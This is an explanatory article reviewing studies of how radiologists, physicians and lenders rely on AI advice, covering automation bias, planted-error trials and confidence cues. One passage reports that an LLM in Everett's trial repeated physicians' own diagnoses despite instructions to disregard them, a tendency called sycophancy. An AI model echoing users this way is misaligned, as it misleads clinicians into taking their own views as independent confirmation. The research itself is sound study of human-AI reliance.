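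In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26. The AI's weight rises to 0.53 in a version that assumes radiologists allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, but that version fits much worse. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, but the AI's weight was well below the radiologists' own in all three versions they tried.

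### Counting the same shadow twice

The best-fitting version also includes a second error, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray, so when both rely on the same shadow, the AI's prediction partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. A blood test pointing to the same diagnosis would add much more information. The radiologists behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent evidence, like the blood test.

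Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. For one patient, a radiologist estimates a 20% chance and the AI predicts 40%. The AI's prediction alone raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 6. If its evidence were entirely independent of hers, she should multiply her own odds of 1:4 by 6, which gives a probability of 60%. With the weights that the researchers estimated, she would report about 32%.

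The radiologist's evidence overlaps with the AI's. Suppose that, among X-rays she rates as having a 20% chance of an abnormality, the AI usually predicts 60% if the abnormality is there and 40% if it isn't. A prediction of 40% is then mild evidence that the abnormality is absent. If the likelihood ratio for that prediction among those X-rays is 0.7, she should have lowered her estimate to about 15%, but she raised it. Giving the AI little weight makes the error smaller, but her estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

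When the AI was unsure, with predictions between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, while the ideal reader would have lowered them. Across all the readings analyzed, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as separate evidence would push a radiologist in the wrong direction 22.5% of the time. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists 0.042 further from the specialists' opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 25.1% of cases where the push was in the right direction and not too strong, it moved them 0.095 closer. In the rest, where the push was in the right direction but could go too far, it moved them 0.032 further away. Weighted by how often each occurred, these effects almost cancel out.

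The researchers take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI. Beliefs about capability could therefore have played a part, since someone who underestimates an AI should give it less weight. But before the experiment, participants had read about the AI's performance, including earlier research in which it did as well as radiologists or better. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, so a widespread belief that it was bad doesn't seem to explain the neglect. However, a radiologist may think an AI is accurate and still think she is better, which was false for most participants.

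### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for twelve of the other forty.

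| Experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The opening run gave readers a good reason to trust the system. A reader who initially considered every level of accuracy equally likely, and who recognised all ten suggestions as right, would now expect the system to be right about 92% of the time (11/12, by Bayes' rule). It was then right 70% of the time. A system with a true accuracy of 70% would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, so the run was also very misleading. In trust calibration terms, the experiment created overtrust and then measured what happened when the advice was wrong. However, all 27 readers saw the same opening run, so the experiment can't show how much the run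 increased their reliance on the suggestions.

Because the AI was simulated, the researchers could choose which suggestions were wrong. A real AI tends to make few errors in a set of fifty images, and those errors may be on images that radiologists also find hard. Radiologists would then do worse on those images even if they ignored the AI. But invented errors may not resemble those a real AI makes.

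The figures also don't compare readers with and without advice, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from right ones. A wrong rating doesn't always mean that a reader followed the AI, because BI-RADS has several categories and she could have chosen a different wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or ones with limited designs. That evidence therefore can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

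Other reader studies support the basic finding. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The groups were tiny, with 30 ratings each, but this comparison isolates the effect of the advice much better.

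Those were commission errors, in which readers accepted a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study of the opposite error. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the share of cancers that the median reader detected fell from 71% to 39%. Readers were less likely to look at the cancer and spent less time looking at it. This suggests that some of them searched the image less carefully because the AI had raised no alarm, rather than seeing the cancer and deferring to the AI.

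### Why less experienced readers gain and lose more

Experience reduced the harm in both the mammography and aneurysm experiments. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between less and more experienced doctors. Twenty radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an "AI" estimate of the cancer risk. Half of the estimates overall were wrong, by at least 33 percentage points. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate, but in only 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. For residents in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

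The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents gave wrong estimates a median rating of 1, while the early-stage residents gave them 3. The advanced residents' trust therefore better matched whether each estimate was correct, probably because they knew enough to see when one didn't fit the findings. The early-stage residents rated correct estimates lower than the advanced residents did (4 against 5), so they were not simply more enthusiastic about AI. Training that made them more sceptical of AI in general could make them reject more correct estimates without helping them spot wrong ones.

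Less experienced readers may gain more from good AI advice because they make more mistakes on their own. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study in Singapore, AI raised the share of cancers detected from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior residents and from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior residents. The increase for consultants, from 68.5% to 70.5%, was not statistically significant. Less experienced readers also have less knowledge to help them catch the AI's mistakes.

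### Knowing how good one is

When people take advice depends on their view of themselves as well as of the adviser. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* by asking people recruited online to estimate the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. The estimates showed both how accurate and how confident participants were. A participant was well calibrated about her own ability if her average confidence matched her accuracy.

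People with lower ability gained more from AI. Among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability more accurately gained more, so the people who gained most were low performers who knew their ability was low. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much if everyone judged their own ability correctly.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among radiologists. Martin, who also worked on the original study, reanalysed public data from all 227 participants in the chest X-ray study, covering 15 findings instead of two and 8,500 radiologist-patient pairs. Radiologists agreed with the specialists 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. These figures are much higher than the 73% of treatment decisions that matched the specialists' opinion in the original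 analysis, which covered different findings and a different kind of decision.

Martin measured the traits in standard deviations, a unit of how much radiologists typically differ from one another, to make them comparable. Among equally calibrated radiologists, one whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 percentage points less from AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, one who was one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more, which is small in absolute terms but about as large as the average gain from AI. Both links were statistically significant.

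The evidence for the link with calibration is weaker than for the link with accuracy. The link was in the expected direction in all 15 further checks, but it was not statistically significant in nine, including the analysis that gave every radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054) and two that measured calibration in other ways. Several checks used only part of the data, which makes a real link harder to detect. The results can't show that teaching radiologists about their own accuracy would help, since well-calibrated radiologists may differ from others in ways besides calibration. Still, they fit Spitzer and Holstein's finding that self-confidence affects whether people hand a case to an AI. Feedback on a radiologist's own error rate may therefore be as useful as information about the software's error rate.

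### What readers hear about the AI

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. None of the experiments described here asked radiologists whether they believed such claims, or randomly assigned them different accuracy figures for the same AI. What radiologists heard about the AI varied mainly between studies, which also differed in many other ways.

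*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites several experiments by Melina Kunar and colleagues on computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. In those experiments, what people heard about the software and how it presented its marks affected how much they over-relied on it.

In breast screening, two readers often assess each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the first reader was either an AI or a radiologist, and a second radiologist then made the final decision. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI's own accuracy was 74.0%, against 84.5% for the radiologists who read first. The second readers corrected many of the AI's errors, but not enough to bring final accuracy up to the level reached after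 a radiologist's first reading. Because the AI was less accurate than the first radiologists, the comparison can't show whether radiologists treat the same opinion differently when it comes from a machine.

Training can also give readers a more realistic picture of an AI than seeing it give ten correct answers in a row. Readers who have seen its mistakes can learn how often it errs and what its errors look like. For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), the AI's vendor showed 22 experienced readers 100 past cases, each with the AI's decision beside the true result. In the chest X-ray experiment, participants saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, along with figures on its overall performance.

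Trust in an AI may change how confident radiologists are in their answers even when it doesn't change the answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents read mammograms, saw an AI's output, and gave reasons for their revisions. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. A study that counts only changed answers would miss this reassurance, which may stop a resident from asking a colleague for a second opinion.

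### Why one experiment found too little reliance and the other too much

The chest X-ray and mammography experiments differed in almost every respect that could affect reliance:

| | Chest X-rays | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A real AI | A simulated AI |
| Form of the advice | A probability for each finding | A single category |
| What readers saw first | Performance figures and 50 examples | Ten correct suggestions |
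| Wrong advice | The AI's own errors | 12 of 40 suggestions, chosen by the researchers |
| Main comparison | Readings with and without AI | Right and wrong suggestions |

The last two rows probably matter most. Dratsch and colleagues examined what happened when the advice was wrong, which can reveal overreliance but is little evidence of whether readers relied enough on good advice. If the inexperienced readers' rates apply to all 40 later mammograms, they misrated about 10 of the 12 with a wrong suggestion and 6 of the 28 with a right one. Most of their errors followed wrong suggestions, but they still got only about 25 of the 40 right, and would have got 28 right by accepting every suggestion.

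If the AI had been wrong on only 2 of the 40 mammograms and the readers had behaved the same way, they would have misrated about 2 with a wrong suggestion and 8 with a right one. They would have got about 31 right, compared with 38 for the AI alone, and a researcher would probably have concluded that they relied on it too little. Readers might check a more accurate AI less often, but the example shows why a result found at a 30% error rate can't be assumed to apply to a system that errs less often.

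The form of the advice may also matter. A radiologist can simply copy a suggested category, but given a probability of 40%, she has to decide how much to adjust her own estimate. After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the AI's confidence level as a safeguard, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The chest X-ray study gives reason for caution, because its participants saw probabilities throughout and the AI did the most harm when those probabilities showed that it was unsure.

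Recording an answer before seeing the advice may also make readers stick to that answer. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists classified 24 cases alone and then again with AI. Correct advice raised their accuracy by only 3%, and wrong advice lowered it by 7%, far less than in the mammography experiment. But in the chest X-ray study, AI didn't improve average accuracy either for participants who gave a first answer or for those who didn't, so recording a first answer is unlikely to be the main reason AI didn't help there.

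Radiologists can also over-rely on one kind of advice from an AI and under-rely on another. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested three radiologists on X-rays of children, some of whom had a bowel obstruction. The AI detected 81.7% of the obstructions, while the radiologists detected 49.7% alone and 47.6% with its help. Yet the share of healthy children they correctly cleared rose from 77.1% to 93.0% with the AI, mostly because of one radiologist who had raised many false alarms. They seem to have used the AI to rule the condition out but not to find it.

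Radiology Today quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the chest X-ray study, as saying that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings. This summarizes the evidence better than either experiment does alone.

### Dividing the cases

Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for giving AI and radiologists separate roles, as RSNA (2025) reports. Results from Agarwal and colleagues support a version of this. They calculated who should decide whether a patient has cloudy areas in the lungs, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the harm from a missed diagnosis. When that harm is very large, the best policy sends 51% of cases to a radiologist, who decides most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own information, the best policy would have them use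 AI in many more cases.

This conclusion applies to radiologists who used one older AI, considered a single finding at a time, and had little chance to learn from their mistakes with it. It also doesn't account for law or liability. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with standard reading, so people and AI can work well together when a programme organises the work around both.

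A radiologist's beliefs about AI would still play a part in her decisions if the cases were divided between her and the software. If the software decides the clear cases and sends her the rest, she learns something about each patient from being sent the case. Agarwal and colleagues note that this may change how difficult she expects a case to be, and they leave its effect on her decisions for later research.

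## Physicians consulting language models

Radiology software usually makes a prediction about every image it receives, but a physician who consults an LLM has to decide whether to ask, what to tell it, and what to do with an answer that may run to several paragraphs. In some trials, physicians gained almost nothing from a model that outscored them, and in others they followed the model's mistakes. Most of these trials used vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient's history, examination and test results.

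### A model that outscored its users

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine diagnose patients. All could use conventional references, and a randomly chosen group could also consult GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. For each one, they proposed diagnoses, listed the findings for and against them, and suggested next steps.

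The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 therefore gained about an eighth of what they could have gained by submitting its answers unchanged.

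Undertrust may explain this result for some of the physicians, who might have read the correct diagnosis and preferred their own. Others might have asked a narrow question or left out the one finding that mattered, and so never seen the answer that GPT-4 gave when it had the whole case. Their scores would not measure how much they trusted GPT-4, because they would have had no good advice to reject.

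Goh's team suggested that the physicians lacked skill and experience in prompting (writing instructions for an LLM). Among them, 32% had never used generative AI before. Their inexperience is consistent with poor use of the tool, but people may also be slow to trust technology that is new to them.

### Showing physicians the whole answer

One way to separate the two explanations is to show every physician the model's full analysis. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) did this with 70 US physicians, using the same vignettes and scoring as the 2024 trial. Participants pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. One group read the model's analysis before writing their own. The other group answered first, pasted in their answers along with the case, read the model's response, and then kept or revised their answers.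 The model also produced a table that compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one.

Physicians averaged 75% without AI, and the model alone scored 87%. Physicians who read the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own answer first had a final average of 82%. The first group therefore closed about four-fifths of the 12-point gap between physicians without AI and the model, and the second closed just over half, both far more than the one-eighth closed in 2024.

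Poor use of GPT-4 probably explains more of the 2024 result than undertrust does. If the physicians in 2024 had mostly seen GPT-4's correct answers and rejected them, showing similar answers to similar physicians a year later should have made less difference. But the comparison is loose, because only 8% of Everett's participants were new to generative AI and none of them used ordinary GPT-4. The 75% also came from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's response, so some of their improvement may be due to looking at the case twice.

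These physicians were quite willing to change their minds. Among the 43 who answered before reading the model's response, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, marked out of 4, later rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, with 102 points gained and 13 lost in total. Fourteen of the 43 wrote nothing to the model beyond what the instructions required, yet all fourteen changed at least one answer after reading its response.

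GPT-4 has also helped physicians make decisions about patient care, as distinct from diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks where information about the patient arrived in stages.

Cusacovich and colleagues tested an assistant that physicians did not have to prompt. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of these, the assistant, built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Physicians working without the assistant could not look anything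 up, so the difference overstates its advantage over a good reference work. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Planted errors

All these results depend on advice that was usually right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) examines what happens when the advice is often wrong. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose to open GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them, chosen at random, got recommendations with no deliberate errors. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for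 three of the six cases.

The scoring resembled Goh's. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for or against them, the choice of a top diagnosis, and the next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
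|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, including the three in which both groups got sound advice. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. If the errors hurt only the participants who consulted ChatGPT, they lost closer to 40 points per flawed case.

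Physicians may also have lost points by under-relying on the advice. One who caught a planted error might have stopped trusting the recommendations in general and rejected some that were right. Her overall score would combine that loss with any from following the errors. Scores varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as they would if some physicians caught the errors and others followed them.

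Every physician in the trial was trained, so it can't show whether training made them harder to mislead, only that 20 hours was not enough to protect them. But half of the advice was wrong, as in the hotel-review experiment, so a physician who trusted GPT-4o as much as its usual accuracy warrants would have seemed too trusting.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Everyone in Qazi's trial got advice from ChatGPT, so the trial compared right advice with wrong advice from the same source. Physicians' scores might have fallen by the same 14 points if the errors had been in a referral letter. Automation bias depends on the adviser being a machine, and the trial can't show whether that made any difference.

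To settle the matter, researchers would need groups that read the same recommendations, right and wrong, but believe that a senior colleague wrote them. The part of the loss that is specific to AI would then be:

$$(\text{score}_{\text{AI, right}} - \text{score}_{\text{AI, wrong}}) - (\text{score}_{\text{colleague, right}} - \text{score}_{\text{colleague, wrong}})$$

If errors lower scores by 14 points whether the advice is labelled as ChatGPT's or a colleague's, the objection is correct. If they lower scores by 14 points under ChatGPT's name but 6 under the colleague's, the 8-point difference comes from how physicians treat AI. Adding a group that receives no advice would show whether 73.3% is worse than these physicians would have scored alone, or only worse than physicians scored with good advice.

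Because the wording stays the same, this design would test the effect of physicians' beliefs about the source, but not whether LLMs' fluent writing misleads people. Sánchez calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. To test the effect of fluency, some participants would have to read errors in a colleague's own hurried notes.

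Some older evidence supports the objection. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. In a related experiment, the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect whether they accepted later ones. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ten correct suggestions in a row made the radiologists in the mammography study less vigilant. Physicians might also give a machine's advice less weight than lay people do, as the professional forecasters did in Logg, Minson and Moore's experiments.

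Cusacovich and colleagues had a comparison that Qazi's trial lacked, because they also ran their assistant in consultations where physicians couldn't see its output. They could therefore count how often physicians reached its wrong diagnoses independently. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. This suggests that about 70% of the apparent deference to wrong advice would have happened anyway, because physicians and the assistant make some of the same mistakes. The remaining 17 percentage points might be overreliance or chance, since the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

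The objection matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, because if physicians absorb bad information from anyone, persuading them that AI is less capable than they think won't help much. It matters less to a patient, who is equally badly off whether her physician's bad information came from an AI or a colleague.

### An accuracy figure and a traffic light

The follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested something close to that. In it, 72 physicians with AI training each worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors for every physician. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

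The light came from three LLMs: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Under the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered beforehand, each would rate its confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation, and the average would set the colour. Red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant an average above that but below 100%, and green meant all three models were completely confident.

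Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half as much as the planted errors lowered scores in the earlier trial, although the model and the physicians were different.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over right and wrong advice, but assessing trust calibration requires knowing the effect on each. Half the recommendations were wrong, so the two effects count equally in the average. If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, they added about 15 points when it was wrong. If they led physicians to reject some right advice and lowered scores by 5 points there, they added about 20 points when the advice was wrong. Both patterns produce the same 7.6-point average, but in a clinic where the model is right nine times in ten, the first would raise the average score by 1.5 points and the second would lower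 it by 2.5.

Physicians who take a red light to mean "probably wrong" may reject a lot of correct advice. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three models are 80% confident in a recommendation. The light turns red, but if that confidence is well founded, the recommendation still has an 80% chance of being right.

It is also unclear which cue caused the improvement. The accuracy figure directly addresses beliefs about capability, since it measures how often this model gets this kind of question right. But a figure from standard tests was presumably far above the 50% that held for these six cases, so a physician who believed it should have trusted the planted errors more. The light gave her information about the specific case, in effect adding the opinion of three more advisers. The light therefore seems the likelier cause, but this is a guess, and a trial with one cue per group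 would be much better evidence.

### Skin disease and a fluent explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared physicians with laypeople, though on different tasks. Participants saw an image classifier's diagnosis either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the regions that had influenced the classifier, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. GPT-4V explained the classifier's prediction even when it was wrong.

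The 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the twelve photographs each person saw. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%.

| Laypeople's change in accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

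GPT-4V's explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the bare diagnosis, it added 4.8 points of accuracy when the AI was right and lost 6.5 points when it was wrong. By these figures, adding the explanation improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A persuasive explanation from a reliable AI can therefore raise average accuracy while making each of the AI's errors more harmful.

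The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and the correct answer could be any of 34 conditions. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected their accuracy, whatever the explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

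That may be true, but these numbers are weak support for it. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. A physician who couldn't identify a rash and copied the AI's wrong answer was overrelying on it in the ordinary sense, but this wouldn't show up as a change in accuracy because the physician's first answer was also wrong.

The same figures suggest that physicians followed correct advice too seldom. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and physicians' own first choices were right 11.5% of the time, so the AI was right and the physician's first choice wrong in at least 67% of cases. With the AI's advice, the share of correct first choices rose by 21.5 points, which means that physicians made the AI's correct answer their first choice in only about a third of those cases. They were more willing to include it somewhere on their list, and the share of lists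 with the correct diagnosis rose from 16.1% to 59.6%. Physicians may have good reasons to hesitate over a photograph with no patient history, but they would have got more than twice as many first diagnoses right by copying the AI.

Xu and colleagues also classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Deferential physicians had been less accurate without AI, and medical students were more often deferential than physicians on the same task. Part of this follows from the definition, because people who know less dermatology will meet it more often even if they ignore the AI. For example, a physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting both cases wrong if she sees two wrong predictions, and she would then count as deferential.

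### Advice before or after a first opinion

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Some gave their own diagnosis first, while others saw the AI's from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential laypeople by 8.4 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, in those who got GPT-4V's explanations. The 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so this rise amounts to three or four people.

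Final accuracy hardly depended on whether laypeople or physicians saw the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The evidence for this comes from cases where the AI was wrong, in which they report worse results for both laypeople and physicians who saw its advice first.

Everett's trial gives weak evidence for the opposite. Physicians who read GPT-4's analysis before answering scored 3 points higher overall than those who answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). The two trials are compatible because Everett's team planted no errors and the model scored 12 points above unaided physicians, so a physician who relied on it heavily would usually do well. Reading advice first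 is likely to help when the adviser is much better than the physician and to hurt when the adviser errs often or on the wrong patients.

In Everett's trial, the physicians' answers unexpectedly influenced the model's when the physicians went first. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model had been instructed to disregard her answers, but LLMs tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. A physician who sees her own diagnoses in the model's list may take this as confirmation, even though the model has partly repeated what she typed.

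A simple fix seems to be for the model to analyse the case before anyone enters the physician's opinion, and for the software to withhold the result until she has answered. Both opinions would then be independent. The participants in Xu's study who answered first worked in much this way, because the classifier made its prediction from the photograph alone. Everett and colleagues did not test this with their model. Answering first may take a little longer. In Everett's trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the physician went first and 631 when the AI did, though the difference could be due to chance.

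### What the physicians believed beforehand

Physicians' beliefs about AI are mostly missing from these trials. Everett and colleagues came closest to recording them. Before the trial, 91% of participants agreed that they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning, and afterwards 99% did. Only about six physicians did not agree at the start, which is too few to show whether openness predicts reliance. Physicians can also be open to using a tool without thinking it very capable. Those who volunteer for a study of AI probably think better of it than their colleagues do.

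Other trials recorded possible proxies for beliefs about AI. Everett's team asked how often participants used generative AI, and the Lahore researchers planned to check whether earlier experience with LLMs changed the effect of the coloured lights. Xu and colleagues found that deferential physicians scored lower on critical thinking. These measures don't show how often physicians expected the model to be right, or whether they thought human-level AI was near.

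Adding the question would take very little effort. Before the first vignette, Qazi's physicians could have estimated how many of GPT-4o's six recommendations would be correct. A physician who expected all six to be correct would have had much less reason to check than one who expected three, and their responses to the planted errors would have shown whether they acted on those expectations.

### Older models and rarer mistakes

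Apart from ChatGPT-5.1, every LLM that advised physicians in these trials belongs to the GPT-4 family.

| Trial | Model | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | The model's own errors |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with custom instructions | The model's own errors |
| Xu and colleagues | Image classifier, explained by GPT-4V | The classifier's errors, about 2.5 in 12 for physicians |
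| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | The model's own errors |
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Planted in 3 of 6 cases for half the physicians |
| *Mitigating Automation Bias* | ChatGPT-5.1 | Planted in 3 of 6 cases for everyone |

By late 2026 the GPT-4 models are several generations old, and OpenAI has also released stronger models than GPT-5.1. The trials that relied on a model's own errors are the most dated, because a newer model would presumably make fewer errors and physicians would gain more by following it. GPT-4 already scored 87% on Everett's vignettes, which leaves little room for a better model to improve on those cases.

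The trials with planted errors are less outdated, since the researchers wrote the mistakes themselves, but a physician would now encounter mistakes less often. If a model errs in one case in fifty, she may go weeks without seeing a mistake, and each correct answer gives her a little more reason not to check the next. None of these trials lasted long enough to show what she would do after those weeks.

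## Lenders, auditors and investment professionals using AI advice

When a loan officer overrides an algorithm and approves a loan, the lender eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. This may be a better test of reliance than a written case because the officer is doing her real job with real money. However, repayment takes months or years, depends partly on luck, and can be observed only for approved loans.

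### A loan at 10% or 20%

Suppose an algorithm puts the chance that a borrower will default on a $10,000 loan at 10%, while the loan officer puts it at 20%. The lender earns $1,500 if he repays and loses $8,000 if he defaults. The expected profit is then:

$$\text{at 10\%: } 0.9 \times 1{,}500 - 0.1 \times 8{,}000 = +550$$

$$\text{at 20\%: } 0.8 \times 1{,}500 - 0.2 \times 8{,}000 = -400$$

Suppose an algorithm recommends approving a loan, but a loan officer correctly estimates a one-in-five chance of default, which is high enough to justify rejecting it. If the lender makes the loan anyway, the borrower will probably repay it, and the officer's objection will look like a mistake. If the lender follows her advice, nobody will find out whether the borrower would have repaid.

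Experience therefore corrects beliefs slowly. If the officer's manager initially thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right, one repayment should make him only 53% sure that the algorithm's estimate is right. If it is, he would need to see the results of about 80 similar loans, on average, to become 95% sure. This assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so he would learn less from 80 loans from one bad year.

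*The Confidence Equation*, a paper in the *Journal of Management Studies*, describes six studies in which participants rated companies' creditworthiness over 30 rounds with advice from an AI, and got feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. Their first estimates gradually moved closer to the AI's, they relied on it more, and they became more accurate. Most still settled on a final estimate between their own first estimate and the AI's. Loan officers get much worse feedback than these participants did, because they may wait years for 30 results and get none for the applicants they turn down.

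### Approving what the AI rejected

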